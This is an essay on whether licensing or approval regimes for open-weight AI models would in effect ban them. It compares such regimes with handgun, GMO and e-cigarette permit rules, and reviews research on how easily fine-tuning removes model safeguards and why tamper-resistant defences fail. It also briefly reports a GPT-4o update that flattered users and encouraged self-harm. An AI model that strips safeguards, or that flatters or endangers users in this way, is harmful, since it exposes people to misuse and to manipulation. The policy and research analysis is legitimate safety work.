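# Whether pre-release approval of open-weight AI models amounts to a de facto ban

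## What open weights and approval regimes are, and how the argument runs

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Since 2023, some legislators, companies and campaign groups, most of them in the United States, have proposed requiring developers to get approval from a government agency or a licensed evaluator before releasing the most powerful AI models. Critics reply that no open-weight model could ever win that approval. If they are right, the rule would be a de facto ban on releasing these models with open weights, even though its text would not prohibit it.

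### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it does this. A developer sets them by running a training program that adjusts them gradually over a huge number of examples. Training is the expensive part, and developers measure its size in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file, the code to run it and enough hardware can run the model.

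The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers. People use the model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests and receive answers, so every request passes through the developer's machines. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, usually on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. A developer can also take a middle course by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or by widening access in stages and watching for trouble at each one. Most of the 2023 writers said "open source" when "open weights" would have been more exact. The training data and training code often stay private, but only the weights matter for the argument here.

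A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help it is able to give. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described several to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, when a senator asked about election misinformation. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, he said that the model refuses to generate some things, the company has usage policies, and its monitoring can detect someone producing suspect tweets in bulk, even if one such tweet would be fine. Only the refusals are in the weights. The monitoring happens on OpenAI's servers and would not be included in a download.

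Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and more training can undo this. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, changes the model's behaviour at low cost. Much of it is benign, such as adapting a model to a language that the original data lacked. But someone can also train a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests until it stops refusing. In a report on open-weight models that a 2023 executive order had called for, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, wrote that customising a model takes far less skill, money and computing power than building one, and that an adversary who has removed the safeguards can then distribute the altered copy.

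Closed models have leaks of their own. Users "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts, and sometimes fine-tune the safeguards away through the API. The difference lies in what the developer can do next. It can close an account, patch a weakness or withdraw a closed model altogether. With open weights, as NTIA noted, it can neither rescind access nor moderate use, and taking the file off a hosting platform does nothing about the copies that people already have. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. Nor can the developer see what people do with a model that runs on their own hardware. (Hospitals and banks like open models for exactly this reason.)

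### What makes a rule an approval regime

In an approval regime, a developer may not release a covered model until a reviewer permits it, or while a reviewer objects. A model is covered if it meets the criteria for review, usually a threshold of training compute, spending or measured capability. The standard of approval sets out who must show what, and with how much certainty, for the model to pass. The familiar precedent is drug regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experimentation combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on that experimentation.

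Other kinds of rule often go by the same names, and Ho (2024) treated disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four distinct proposals. To see the difference, suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen.

- Under an approval regime, the reviewer can refuse, and the weights stay unpublished.
- Under mandatory testing without a pass mark, the developer must run the tests or submit to them. It may then publish anyway, with the bad result on record.
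- Under a notification rule, it tells the agency about the model and publishes.
- Under a rule that only penalises harm, nobody looks beforehand, and a court or regulator steps in once somebody has been hurt.

Any of these might deter a developer from publishing weights, for example if it expects a ruinous lawsuit. But the claim that no open model could win approval applies only where developers need approval before release.

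It is not always clear whether a proposal requires approval or only testing. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment, with penalties for non-compliance. A requirement to submit a system for testing does not by itself make deployment conditional on passing. Two company proposals from June 2026 differ on this point. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* interprets them, OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's proposed regime, modelled on aviation safety, would let the government block or reverse one.

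NTIA's survey of policy options listed a ban on the wide distribution of weights separately from other possible restrictions, including official review before release and mandatory staged release. The critics claim that, for open-weight models, requiring approval amounts to a ban.

### The licensing debate of 2023

The idea of licensing AI models reached a wide audience at the hearing of 16 May 2023. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Developers would have to make a safety case to qualified outsiders, explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms.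 He also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

Recall and revocation suit drugs and online services, but they do little against a file that thousands of people have copied. Neither Altman nor Marcus seems to have had such a file in mind when proposing them. Altman did address open models when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on scope. He said the law should not stop open-source models, small companies or researchers working at a smaller scale, and that the easiest way to spare them would be a threshold of training compute. He would have preferred a capability threshold, and suggested as examples the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* likewise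 said that open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should face neither licences nor audits. Altman did not explain to Ossoff what would happen to an open model above the threshold.

In *The AI Challenge*, Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google and Microsoft, inferred that Altman was suggesting open source should stop at the threshold. Chavez was writing in June 2023, a week after Blumenthal and Hawley had complained to Meta about the release of its LLaMA model to anyone, without monitoring. Hawley had also published principles under which companies working on generative AI would need a licence, apparently regardless of the model's size. Chavez wrote that such a requirement "seems incompatible with open source development and distribution of AI". But he allowed that he couldn't rule out, without more detail, that a licensed company could still publish its model.

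That September, Senator Blumenthal's office published a fuller framework for the two senators. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To be licensed, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions apply to a company's conduct, and the framework sets no score that a model must reach. It also has no provision on open weights, so a lenient oversight body could have licensed a developer of open models and a strict one could have refused. The Future of Life Institute, among others, supported the framework in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth group Encode Justice.

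Some of the best-known early opponents of licensing did not claim that no open model could pass. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023 by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that governments could not enforce licensing and that it would concentrate power in a few companies. Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the day, had needed 384 graphics processors for two months, at a cost they put below a million dollars. As such costs fell, there would soon be too many capable developers to police, so licensing could help for a few years at most. Kapoor and Narayanan also granted that open models carry risks and need guardrails. Someone could accept all of this and still think that an open model might pass a review.

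In July, fast.ai co-founder Jeremy Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation* were incompatible with open frontier models. That white paper, published the same month, proposed safety standards for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, backed by a supervisory authority or by licences. As Howard quotes it, the white paper advised against open-sourcing potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". Howard asked readers to imagine an open model trained in the same way and on the same data as a closed model that a regulator had already approved. He wrote that the open model "can still never provide the same safety guarantees", because anyone could put it to any use and fine-tune it for new tasks. He also thought the EU's AI Act, then in draft, "may effectively ban"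 open foundation models on similar principles.

Howard also argued, like Kapoor and Narayanan, that controls of this kind would fail, because people would steal weights or pool their computers to train their own models. The two views are compatible, since a rule can stop every law-abiding publisher of open weights without stopping thieves.

The sides are no longer the same as in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that OpenAI has since signed an industry letter supporting open weights, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred others.

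### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Howard nor Chavez laid the argument out in steps. A reconstruction that is fair to both might run:

1. A model passes only if someone shows that its misuse risk is acceptable.
2. Anyone can remove the safeguards on open weights, so safeguards earn an open-weight model no credit.
3. Nobody can bound what later users will do with the weights.
4. So no open-weight model can pass.
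5. So the regime is a ban on open-weight models.

The argument depends heavily on what "acceptable" means. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, even a computer or a pen, is harmless. If approval required such a guarantee, the regime would ban every general-purpose model, including closed ones, since people jailbreak them. The rule would affect open models in particular only if the reviewer tolerated some risk and credited closed models with safeguards and monitoring that open models cannot keep.

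A reviewer who tolerates some risk then needs a baseline to compare it with. NTIA proposed assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that already posed by closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. It cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. It also conceded that the evidence is thin, because researchers mostly study models after release and can infer little from them about the next one. Under premise 1, this lack of evidence counts against the developer, who has to show that the risk is acceptable, whereas it would count against the agency under a rule that let developers publish unless the agency proved danger.

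Premise 3 also does not establish the conclusion in 4. Nobody can list in advance everything that strangers will do with a downloaded model, but the harm may still have an upper limit, because the model's capabilities limit the help people can get from it. The critic therefore needs a further premise, that every covered model has a dangerous capability once its safeguards are gone, or at least that nobody could convince a reviewer otherwise. A dangerous capability here means the ability to give material help with mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks or similar harm.

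Three invented models make it easier to see where this matters.

| | Training compute (operations) | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, a small research model | 10^24 | Not at issue unless a reviewer examines it |
| Model B, a large model | 3 × 10^25 | None, even after hostile fine-tuning |
| Model C, a frontier model | 3 × 10^26 | Present, and only safeguards hold it back |

Model C is the case the argument fits. Fine-tuning removes its safeguards, the model can then help with a weapon or a serious attack, and anyone may have a copy. A reviewer who took premise 1 at all seriously would have trouble approving open release, though the developer could still offer Model C through an API. So even here, "ban" in step 5 has to mean a ban on publishing the weights, not on the model itself.

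Premise 2 is true of Model B, so its safeguards deserve no credit, but this makes no difference because the model has no dangerous capability for them to block. Its approval depends on whether its developer can show that the capability is absent and whether that counts as grounds for approval under the standard. If the standard literally requires guarantees, Model B fails, as does every other model.

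Model A took a thirtieth as much compute to train as Model B. If the compute threshold for review were anywhere between the two, Model A would not be reviewed, and premise 1 would not apply to it. It would lose that protection if the threshold were lowered far enough. The first analysis thezvi came across of a 2026 licensing bill with very high revenue and spending thresholds found that the bill would not kill open source, but that the regulator could move the thresholds (*AI #179 Part 2*).

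## When a permit requirement counts as a ban

An approval regime need not mention open weights at all, so the critics' charge is that it would be a de facto ban: a rule that forbids nothing in its text but that no member of some class can satisfy in practice. People often use the phrase more loosely than that. Suppose a city requires every food truck to have a licence. Truck owners might complain of a "ban" in any of these situations:

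- The city licenses only trucks with a smokeless grill, and nobody makes one.
- Smokeless grills are on sale, but owners dislike them and no truck has one.
- The city has a single inspector, and applicants wait for years.
- The city licenses most trucks within a week but refuses every truck that sells fried food.

Suppose a city licenses food trucks only if they have a certain grill. If nobody makes that grill, the rule is a de facto ban on all food trucks. If owners could buy the grill but don't because they dislike it, the rule isn't a ban, since any owner who bought one would get a licence. The city would issue no licences in either case, so its records would look the same. A city that refuses every truck that fries food has a de facto ban on those trucks only. Slow inspections are a harder case, because every truck might meet the conditions and still be waiting for approval. But if the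 wait outlasts the working life of a truck, its owner is no better off than after a refusal.

Every permit rule excludes something, so the phrase "some class" needs a limit. If the class could be "trucks that fail the inspection," every inspection would be a ban. Members of the class must share some feature besides failing, such as selling fried food or, for AI models, having downloadable weights.

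### California's new pistols

Under California's Unsafe Handgun Act of 1999, shops can sell a new handgun only if the model has passed laboratory tests and appears on a state list called the Roster. In 2007 the state began requiring two safety features on most semiautomatic pistols new to the list. A chamber load indicator shows whether a round is in the chamber, and a magazine disconnect keeps the pistol from firing when the magazine is out. From May 2013 the state also required microstamping, which imprints the pistol's make, model and serial number in microscopic characters on every cartridge case it fires.

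In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), his ruling in Boland v. Bonta, Judge Cormac Carney of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found that no manufacturer in the world made a pistol with the technology California required. The state had added no new semiautomatic pistols to its handgun Roster since the requirement took effect. All 832 handguns on the Roster in March 2023 were older models that the law let shops keep selling. The state had triggered the requirement by certifying that no patent restricted the technology, and it later conceded that this certification did not confirm that the technology was available.

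This is very close to requiring a grill that nobody makes, though it is unclear whether manufacturers could have made such pistols if they had tried. Michael Beddow, a forensic firearms examiner, concluded in a 2005 study that microstamping was unsuitable for mass implementation because engineers would have to adapt it to each make and model. His finding concerns cost and difficulty, and he also testified that he knew of no manufacturer that had tried to implement microstamping.

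Only 32 pistols on the Roster had both of the older safety features, and that number was inflated because the state lists the same gun in another colour as a separate model. Industry witnesses told Carney that buyers did not want the features and that manufacturers would not pay to add them. He suspended all three requirements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then reinstated the requirements for the two older features while California appealed, but left the microstamping requirement suspended, according to *Member Alert* (2026) from the California Rifle & Pistol Association (CRPA), one of the plaintiffs.

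According to the California Department of Justice's *Appellant's Supplemental Brief* (2025), another 73 pistols with one or both features had gone on sale by the end of April 2025, and more than a dozen manufacturers were offering such pistols. The state added 25 more models on a single day in September 2026. These totals probably also count some variants twice. So manufacturers could add the features, and many did once doing so let them sell new pistols in California. After 2013 they had little reason to, since the microstamping requirement would have kept a new pistol off the Roster anyway, although few had added them between 2007 and 2013 either. The low count in 2023 was therefore poor evidence that the two features were infeasible.

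Carney did not need to decide whether the law was a ban. California argued that people could still buy plenty of other guns, and he replied that "a law does not have to be a complete ban on possession" to infringe the right to bear arms. In his preliminary ruling, he found only that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and the appeal was still undecided in September 2026. California has meanwhile replaced the microstamping rule with a different one that takes effect later, and considers that part of the dispute moot.

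Opponents of the handgun law have been fairly careful in describing how much it shuts out. The *Plaintiffs Appellees Supp Brief* (2025) objects that the law blocks most of the handgun models of the past decade or so. In a parallel case, the *Amended Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California refers to "a large segment of modern handguns".

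### Europe's genetically modified crops

The European Communities, as the EU was then called in trade law, had a procedure for approving genetically modified crops, and companies had applied under it. But from June 1999 to August 2003 the approvals stopped. Howse and Horn's *European Communities* (2009) describes this as a political decision by the member states to grant no more approvals until they had agreed on a stricter system. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization. According to USTR's *Biotechnology Facts* (2006), the American complaint was that the EU could have decided the pending applications and did not.

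The European side denied there was any moratorium. According to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*, the Commission also said it had never banned safe genetically modified products, and pointed to more than 30 food and feed products it had approved.

In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the European Communities' moratorium on approving biotech products. According to the WTO's summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel called the moratorium "general" because it covered every application pending in August 2003, and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. Five member states, the Commission, or both had held up approvals by acting or failing to act. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

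But the panel classed the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay final decisions, not as a ban on the crops, and found that it broke a duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay. *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, objected that a moratorium, whether de facto or formal, is a ban on imports. That seems right for an exporter with a pending application, since it could not sell that crop either way.

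The distinction between delay and prohibition matters more for what the government has to do next. In the same dispute, the panel asked whether risk assessments supported the outright prohibitions that some member states had imposed on particular crops, and found that none did. A government guilty only of delay has to make a decision, which can be a rejection, but doesn't have to justify a prohibition. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a campaign briefing on the panel's interim ruling, says that countries could still reject an application and that the Europeans' fault was failing to apply their own rules properly. According to IISD, a research institute that reported on the interim ruling, the panel took the moratorium to have ended when the Commission's side approved a sweet maize called Bt-11 in 2004.

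A shorter delay or a smaller cost may fall well short of a ban. American courts have faced this question with gun permits. The Supreme Court accepted permit schemes with objective conditions in a footnote to its 2022 *Bruen* decision, but warned that long waits or high fees could make them unlawful, as Bloomberg Law's *California's Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Hawaii cancels a handgun permit if the holder has not bought a gun within 30 days, and requires owners to take some newly acquired guns to a police station for inspection. Two Honolulu gun owners missed the 30-day deadline and had to start again. The Ninth Circuit upheld both rules six to five, calling them "modest, procedural burdens", according to *Ninth Circuit Court Just Upheld of These Ridiculous Gun Laws* (2026) in Townhall, a conservative outlet that considered the ruling outrageous.

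### Flavoured e-cigarettes

Companies cannot lawfully sell an e-cigarette in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", so the burden of proof is on the applicant, as it is in the argument about AI models. In September 2020 two companies, Triton and Vapetasia, applied to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids, submitting existing studies and plans for keeping the products away from young people. The FDA announced in August 2021 that flavoured products would need new studies, and shortly afterwards it refused both companies for lack of evidence, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC, d/b/a Triton Distribution*.

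According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*, by January 2025 the FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes and four menthol ones, but none with dessert, candy or fruit flavours. Reason, in *The Supreme Court Blesses the FDA's Rejection of Flavored Nicotine Vapes*, called this a de facto ban on flavours other than tobacco and menthol, which at least identifies the right class of products. The headline of Congressional Digest's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) was broader, saying that the Supreme Court had upheld a "Federal Ban on Flavored E-Cigarettes". That is not quite right, because menthol is a flavour and the FDA had authorised four menthol products.

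The companies complained that the FDA had unfairly changed its demands. One appeals court had agreed with them, and others had rejected similar challenges (Robinson, 2025, *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub*). In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FDA on the main point, without ruling on whether there was a ban. It sent a narrower question, whether an error had affected the outcome, back to the lower court.

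It remains unclear whether a fruit-flavoured product could have passed with better evidence. According to Howe (2025), in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, Justice Sotomayor thought the agency had been flexible about the form of the evidence while keeping to the statutory standard. If she was right, sweet flavours may have been like the unpopular grill, with a route to approval that no applicant had completed. If no realistic study could ever have satisfied the FDA, Reason was right. Zero approvals is compatible with both explanations, but a single later approval of a fruit flavour would show that approval was possible.

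### Four questions for an AI regime

The three disputes depended on different facts, and each tribunal applied its own body of law, so none of them provides a legal test for AI rules. But they suggest what to find out before calling a permit requirement a ban.

| | New pistols in California | Genetically modified crops in the EU | Sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any applicant pass? | Not with microstamping required, the court found | Yes, once officials make a decision | Disputed |
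| Does any applicant pass? | None from May 2013 to March 2023 | No pending application during the moratorium; one crop in 2004 | None by January 2025 |
| How long does a decision take? | Not at issue | Too long in 24 of 27 cases | About a year for Triton and Vapetasia |
| Which class is shut out? | New semiautomatic models | Crops with pending applications | Sweet flavours, but not tobacco or menthol |

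Whether any open-weight model can pass depends on what the reviewer requires. If a rule accepts only models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning, and no developer knows how to build such safeguards into open weights, the rule resembles the microstamping requirement, and the critics are right about every open model it covers. If the reviewer also accepts proof that a model has no dangerous capability, some open models may pass and others fail. The answer can also change if an AI regulator later makes its conditions harder to meet, as California did in 2007 and again in 2013.

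The number of approvals can be interpreted only alongside the number of applications. A regulator that has approved no open models in two years may have refused fifty applications or received none. If developers don't apply because they expect a refusal, the regime keeps open models off the market without refusing any, but this doesn't show that an open model had no chance of approval. Even one approval refutes the claim that no open model can pass, at least under the standard in force at the time.

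Delay is probably worse for AI developers than for gun manufacturers. In 2023, Californians were still buying pistols designed before 2007, whereas a language model that waited four years for approval would be obsolete. But a slow reviewer delays closed models too, so critics can blame delay for a ban on open models only if the reviewer takes longer over them or if the same delay harms them more. A legislature can also fix the delay by setting a deadline, without lowering the standard for approval.

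### All open models, or some of them

The claim that the regime bans open-weight models means that every such model would fail review. One open model that passes, or that can lawfully be released without review, refutes it. A single refusal is enough to establish the narrower claim that the regime bans some open-weight models, meaning at least one.

The argument against approval regimes mostly supports the narrower claim. It clearly applies to only one of the three invented models, Model C, which has a dangerous capability held back only by its safeguards. A critic who wants to extend the argument to open models in general has to show that the regime covers all of them and that none could satisfy it.

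Some versions of the claim are broad because the proposal behind them was broad. Chavez had some reason to write about open-source AI in general, since Hawley's proposed licence seemed to have no size threshold. Howard's main argument was about open frontier models, but his warning about the EU's draft law was about open foundation models generally.

We can test whether openness causes a refusal by comparing two applications for the same model, one to offer it through an API and one to publish the weights. With Model C, the reviewer might well allow the API and refuse the weights, and the difference would be due to openness. Model B has no dangerous capability, so a reviewer who accepts the evidence of that would allow both. A reviewer who demands a guarantee against all misuse would refuse both, so openness would not be the cause. The broad claim about open models holds only if the reviewer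 is strict enough to refuse Model B's weights but lenient enough to allow the same model through an API. This is possible if, for instance, the reviewer distrusts all tests for dangerous capabilities and relies on monitoring instead.

The narrower claim may still be a serious complaint. California told Carney that the plaintiffs could buy hundreds of older handguns, but he did not think this answered the complaint of people who wanted a modern one. A developer or researcher who needs a frontier model with open weights could likewise argue that being free to publish small models is no substitute. But a critic who argues this no longer claims that the regime bans open models as such, and has to explain why the public should be able to download the most capable ones.

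## What a developer can no longer control once weights are public

Two of the critics' premises are about technology: anyone can remove the safeguards on open weights (premise 2), and nobody can bound what later users will do with the weights (premise 3). The evidence for premise 2 is strong by 2026, though it needs some qualification. Premise 3 is true if it means that nobody can predict later misuse, but a reviewer can approve a model without predicting it. Premise 3 would rule out every approval only if it meant that the misuse has no upper limit, which is probably wrong for the most serious harms.

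### Why refusals and filters come off

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous amount of text. Developers later add refusal training, which changes how the model responds to harmful requests but leaves most of the knowledge needed to answer them in place. Some developers also try to delete that knowledge from the finished model. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone such attempts within dozens of steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

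The small amount of retraining needed is a sign that the model already had the ability. A few dozen examples are too few to teach a model chemistry or programming, but they can change whether it answers questions about them.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on 21 open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. They ran nine kinds of attack on each model, trying 40 settings of each, and then sent harmful requests to the altered models. They scored each answer between 0 and 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

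The condition about general ability matters because a clumsy attack can badly damage a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition, some models had compliance scores that made them look very harmful, but they had probably lost the ability to give much practical help. A test that counts only refusals can therefore exaggerate the danger of an altered model.

Filters are separate programs that check a user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. A company with a closed model runs them on its own servers, where users can't remove them. The developer of an open-weight model can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published filters are still worth having because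 they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and because other companies can build them into products.

### What removal costs

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, estimates that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, even when the developer has fine-tuned the model to resist tampering.

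In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. The Irish Times republished the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details. The report is good evidence that safeguards can be removed, but weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't establish that the answers were accurate or would have helped a criminal much.

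Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by a single popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells safety testing to AI developers, said the work once required a senior data scientist but can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. The maker of the tool that the Financial Times used claimed that people had created more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. These are his own figures, and many of the downloads may be repeats or idle curiosity. He also said he had removed Gemma 4's refusals within 90 minutes of its release.

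Google replied that the problem was known and "facing all open models", and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company assesses what its open models can do and does not release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta claimed that the refusals would survive. Both cited checks made before release, which an approval regime would also have to rely on.

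### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers are trying to make refusals survive fine-tuning. A common approach is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, then adjust the weights so that the model still behaves safely afterward. The inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them, and that those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Hossain and colleagues tested five models with such defences, using weights that the inventors had published, and all five failed, as did the other models in the study.

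A newer method, PATCHER, does better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, notes that most earlier defences are designed for fine-tuning that uses little computing power and makes limited changes to a model. An attacker who retrains all the weights gets past them. PATCHER simulates a longer attack of this kind, and saves computing power by reusing each simulated attack for many rounds of defensive training. The researchers then attacked a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model using three sets of harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards on one of their three benchmarks.

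| Training before the attack | First attack set | Second attack set | Third attack set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no special defence | 56 | 70 | 76 |
| Booster | 57 | 68 | 78 |
| Vaccine | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| TAR | 91 | 92 | 97 |
| PATCHER | 18 | 37 | 71 |

The older defences (Booster, Vaccine and TAR) did about as well as no special defence, or worse. PATCHER's advantage is large against the first attack set and small against the third. The researchers' headline claim, that it cuts the attack success rate by between 53 and 68 per cent compared with the second-best method, is based on the first attack set, where that method was ordinary fine-tuning. Across all three benchmarks, between 16 and 71 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded. The inventors ran these tests themselves, and earlier defences have tended to look worse once outsiders attacked them.

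Even an 18 per cent success rate may be too high for the most serious harms. If each attempt had an independent 18 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are probably not independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time, but an attacker who has the weights can also keep fine-tuning the model.

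Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make this too much trouble. They doubt that current defences achieve even that, because thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training examples might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big. Larger models cost more to retrain, which helps a little, but only one person has to pay. A defence that raised the price of removing safeguards to $10,000 would deter most people from doing it themselves, but they could still download the modified model from someone who had.

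Premise 2 mostly holds. A reviewer worried about a terrorist group or a competent hacker should assume they will have the model without its safeguards. The premise is too strong for accidents and casual misuse, because many people will run the official version and its refusals will stop some of them, although ready-made altered copies weaken even this protection. Premise 2 would also become false if somebody invented a lasting defence. It applies only to safeguards, which hold back an ability the model already has. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never acquire the ability, and an attacker has less to unlock.

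### Why later use is open-ended

A reviewer examines one version of the weights at one point in time, but people will later use altered versions, with tools that don't exist yet, on machines the developer can't see.

Altered versions are very common. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish their own adaptations as well as download others. An adaptation can add harmful abilities as well as remove refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Many models are also modified several times in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for any harm they cause.

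A model can also become more useful long after its release, because people find better ways of using it. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power for intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone with an old model's weights can try new techniques on it. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning and repeated reasoning significantly improved on a model's advertised capabilities. They also describe a model with little knowledge of biological threats, because its developers had filtered the subject out of its training data. It could still answer questions on the subject when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model that can search the web might find such documents itself, although Casper and colleagues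 know of no direct test comparing how well models with and without prior knowledge of a subject do this.

The developer of an open model also loses the means to notice misuse and to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. People have since been downloading that model more than three million times a month. Hosting platforms can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A developer can also publish a safer replacement, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that this may make the old model obsolete sooner. But anyone who kept a copy can continue to use and share it.

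Researchers have looked for ways to keep some control, such as holding part of the model back on the developer's servers, tying the model to particular secure chips, or publishing it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues found problems with all three. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, few users have the specialised chips, and encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, over a thousand times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. A model that people can't run without the developer's cooperation is also not open-weight in the usual sense, and Casper and colleagues discuss these methods only as intermediate steps before a full release.

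### What "cannot be bounded" might mean

If a reviewer asks a developer to bound the misuse of an open-weight model and the developer replies that nobody can, that reply could mean at least three things, with very different consequences for the application.

Nobody can show that a model will never be misused, which may be what the developer means. Like Howard's point about pens, this applies to every general-purpose model, open or closed, so it gives no reason to treat open weights differently.

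Nobody can predict precisely how a model will be misused, and releasing the weights makes this harder because people will modify the model and use it out of sight. Nobody can say, for example, how many fraudsters will be using a given model in 2028. But a rough estimate is good enough if even its pessimistic end is acceptable. A city that licenses food trucks can't predict how many customers will fall ill, yet it can still decide that a truck with a working fridge is safe enough. An imprecise estimate causes trouble mainly in borderline cases, where the pessimistic end is unacceptable and the optimistic end is fine.

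Once weights are public, a developer can no longer control how people modify or use the model. But the model's capabilities still limit how much it can help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, so evidence about those capabilities could persuade a reviewer that the risk is acceptable. If skilled testers train a model for harm and still get no useful help with a weapon, someone who downloads it is unlikely to get much either, at least with current techniques. OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test of this kind on its gpt-oss models and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

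A model's capabilities limit how much it can help each user, but not how many people use it, and for some harms the number of users matters more. A modified image model can easily produce an abusive image, and the problem is so large because people can produce as many as they like; fraud is similar. Open-weight models would be much harder to approve under a regime that aimed to limit the total volume of such harms. Measuring what a model can do is much more useful to a regime focused on dangerous capabilities, such as help with mass-casualty weapons.

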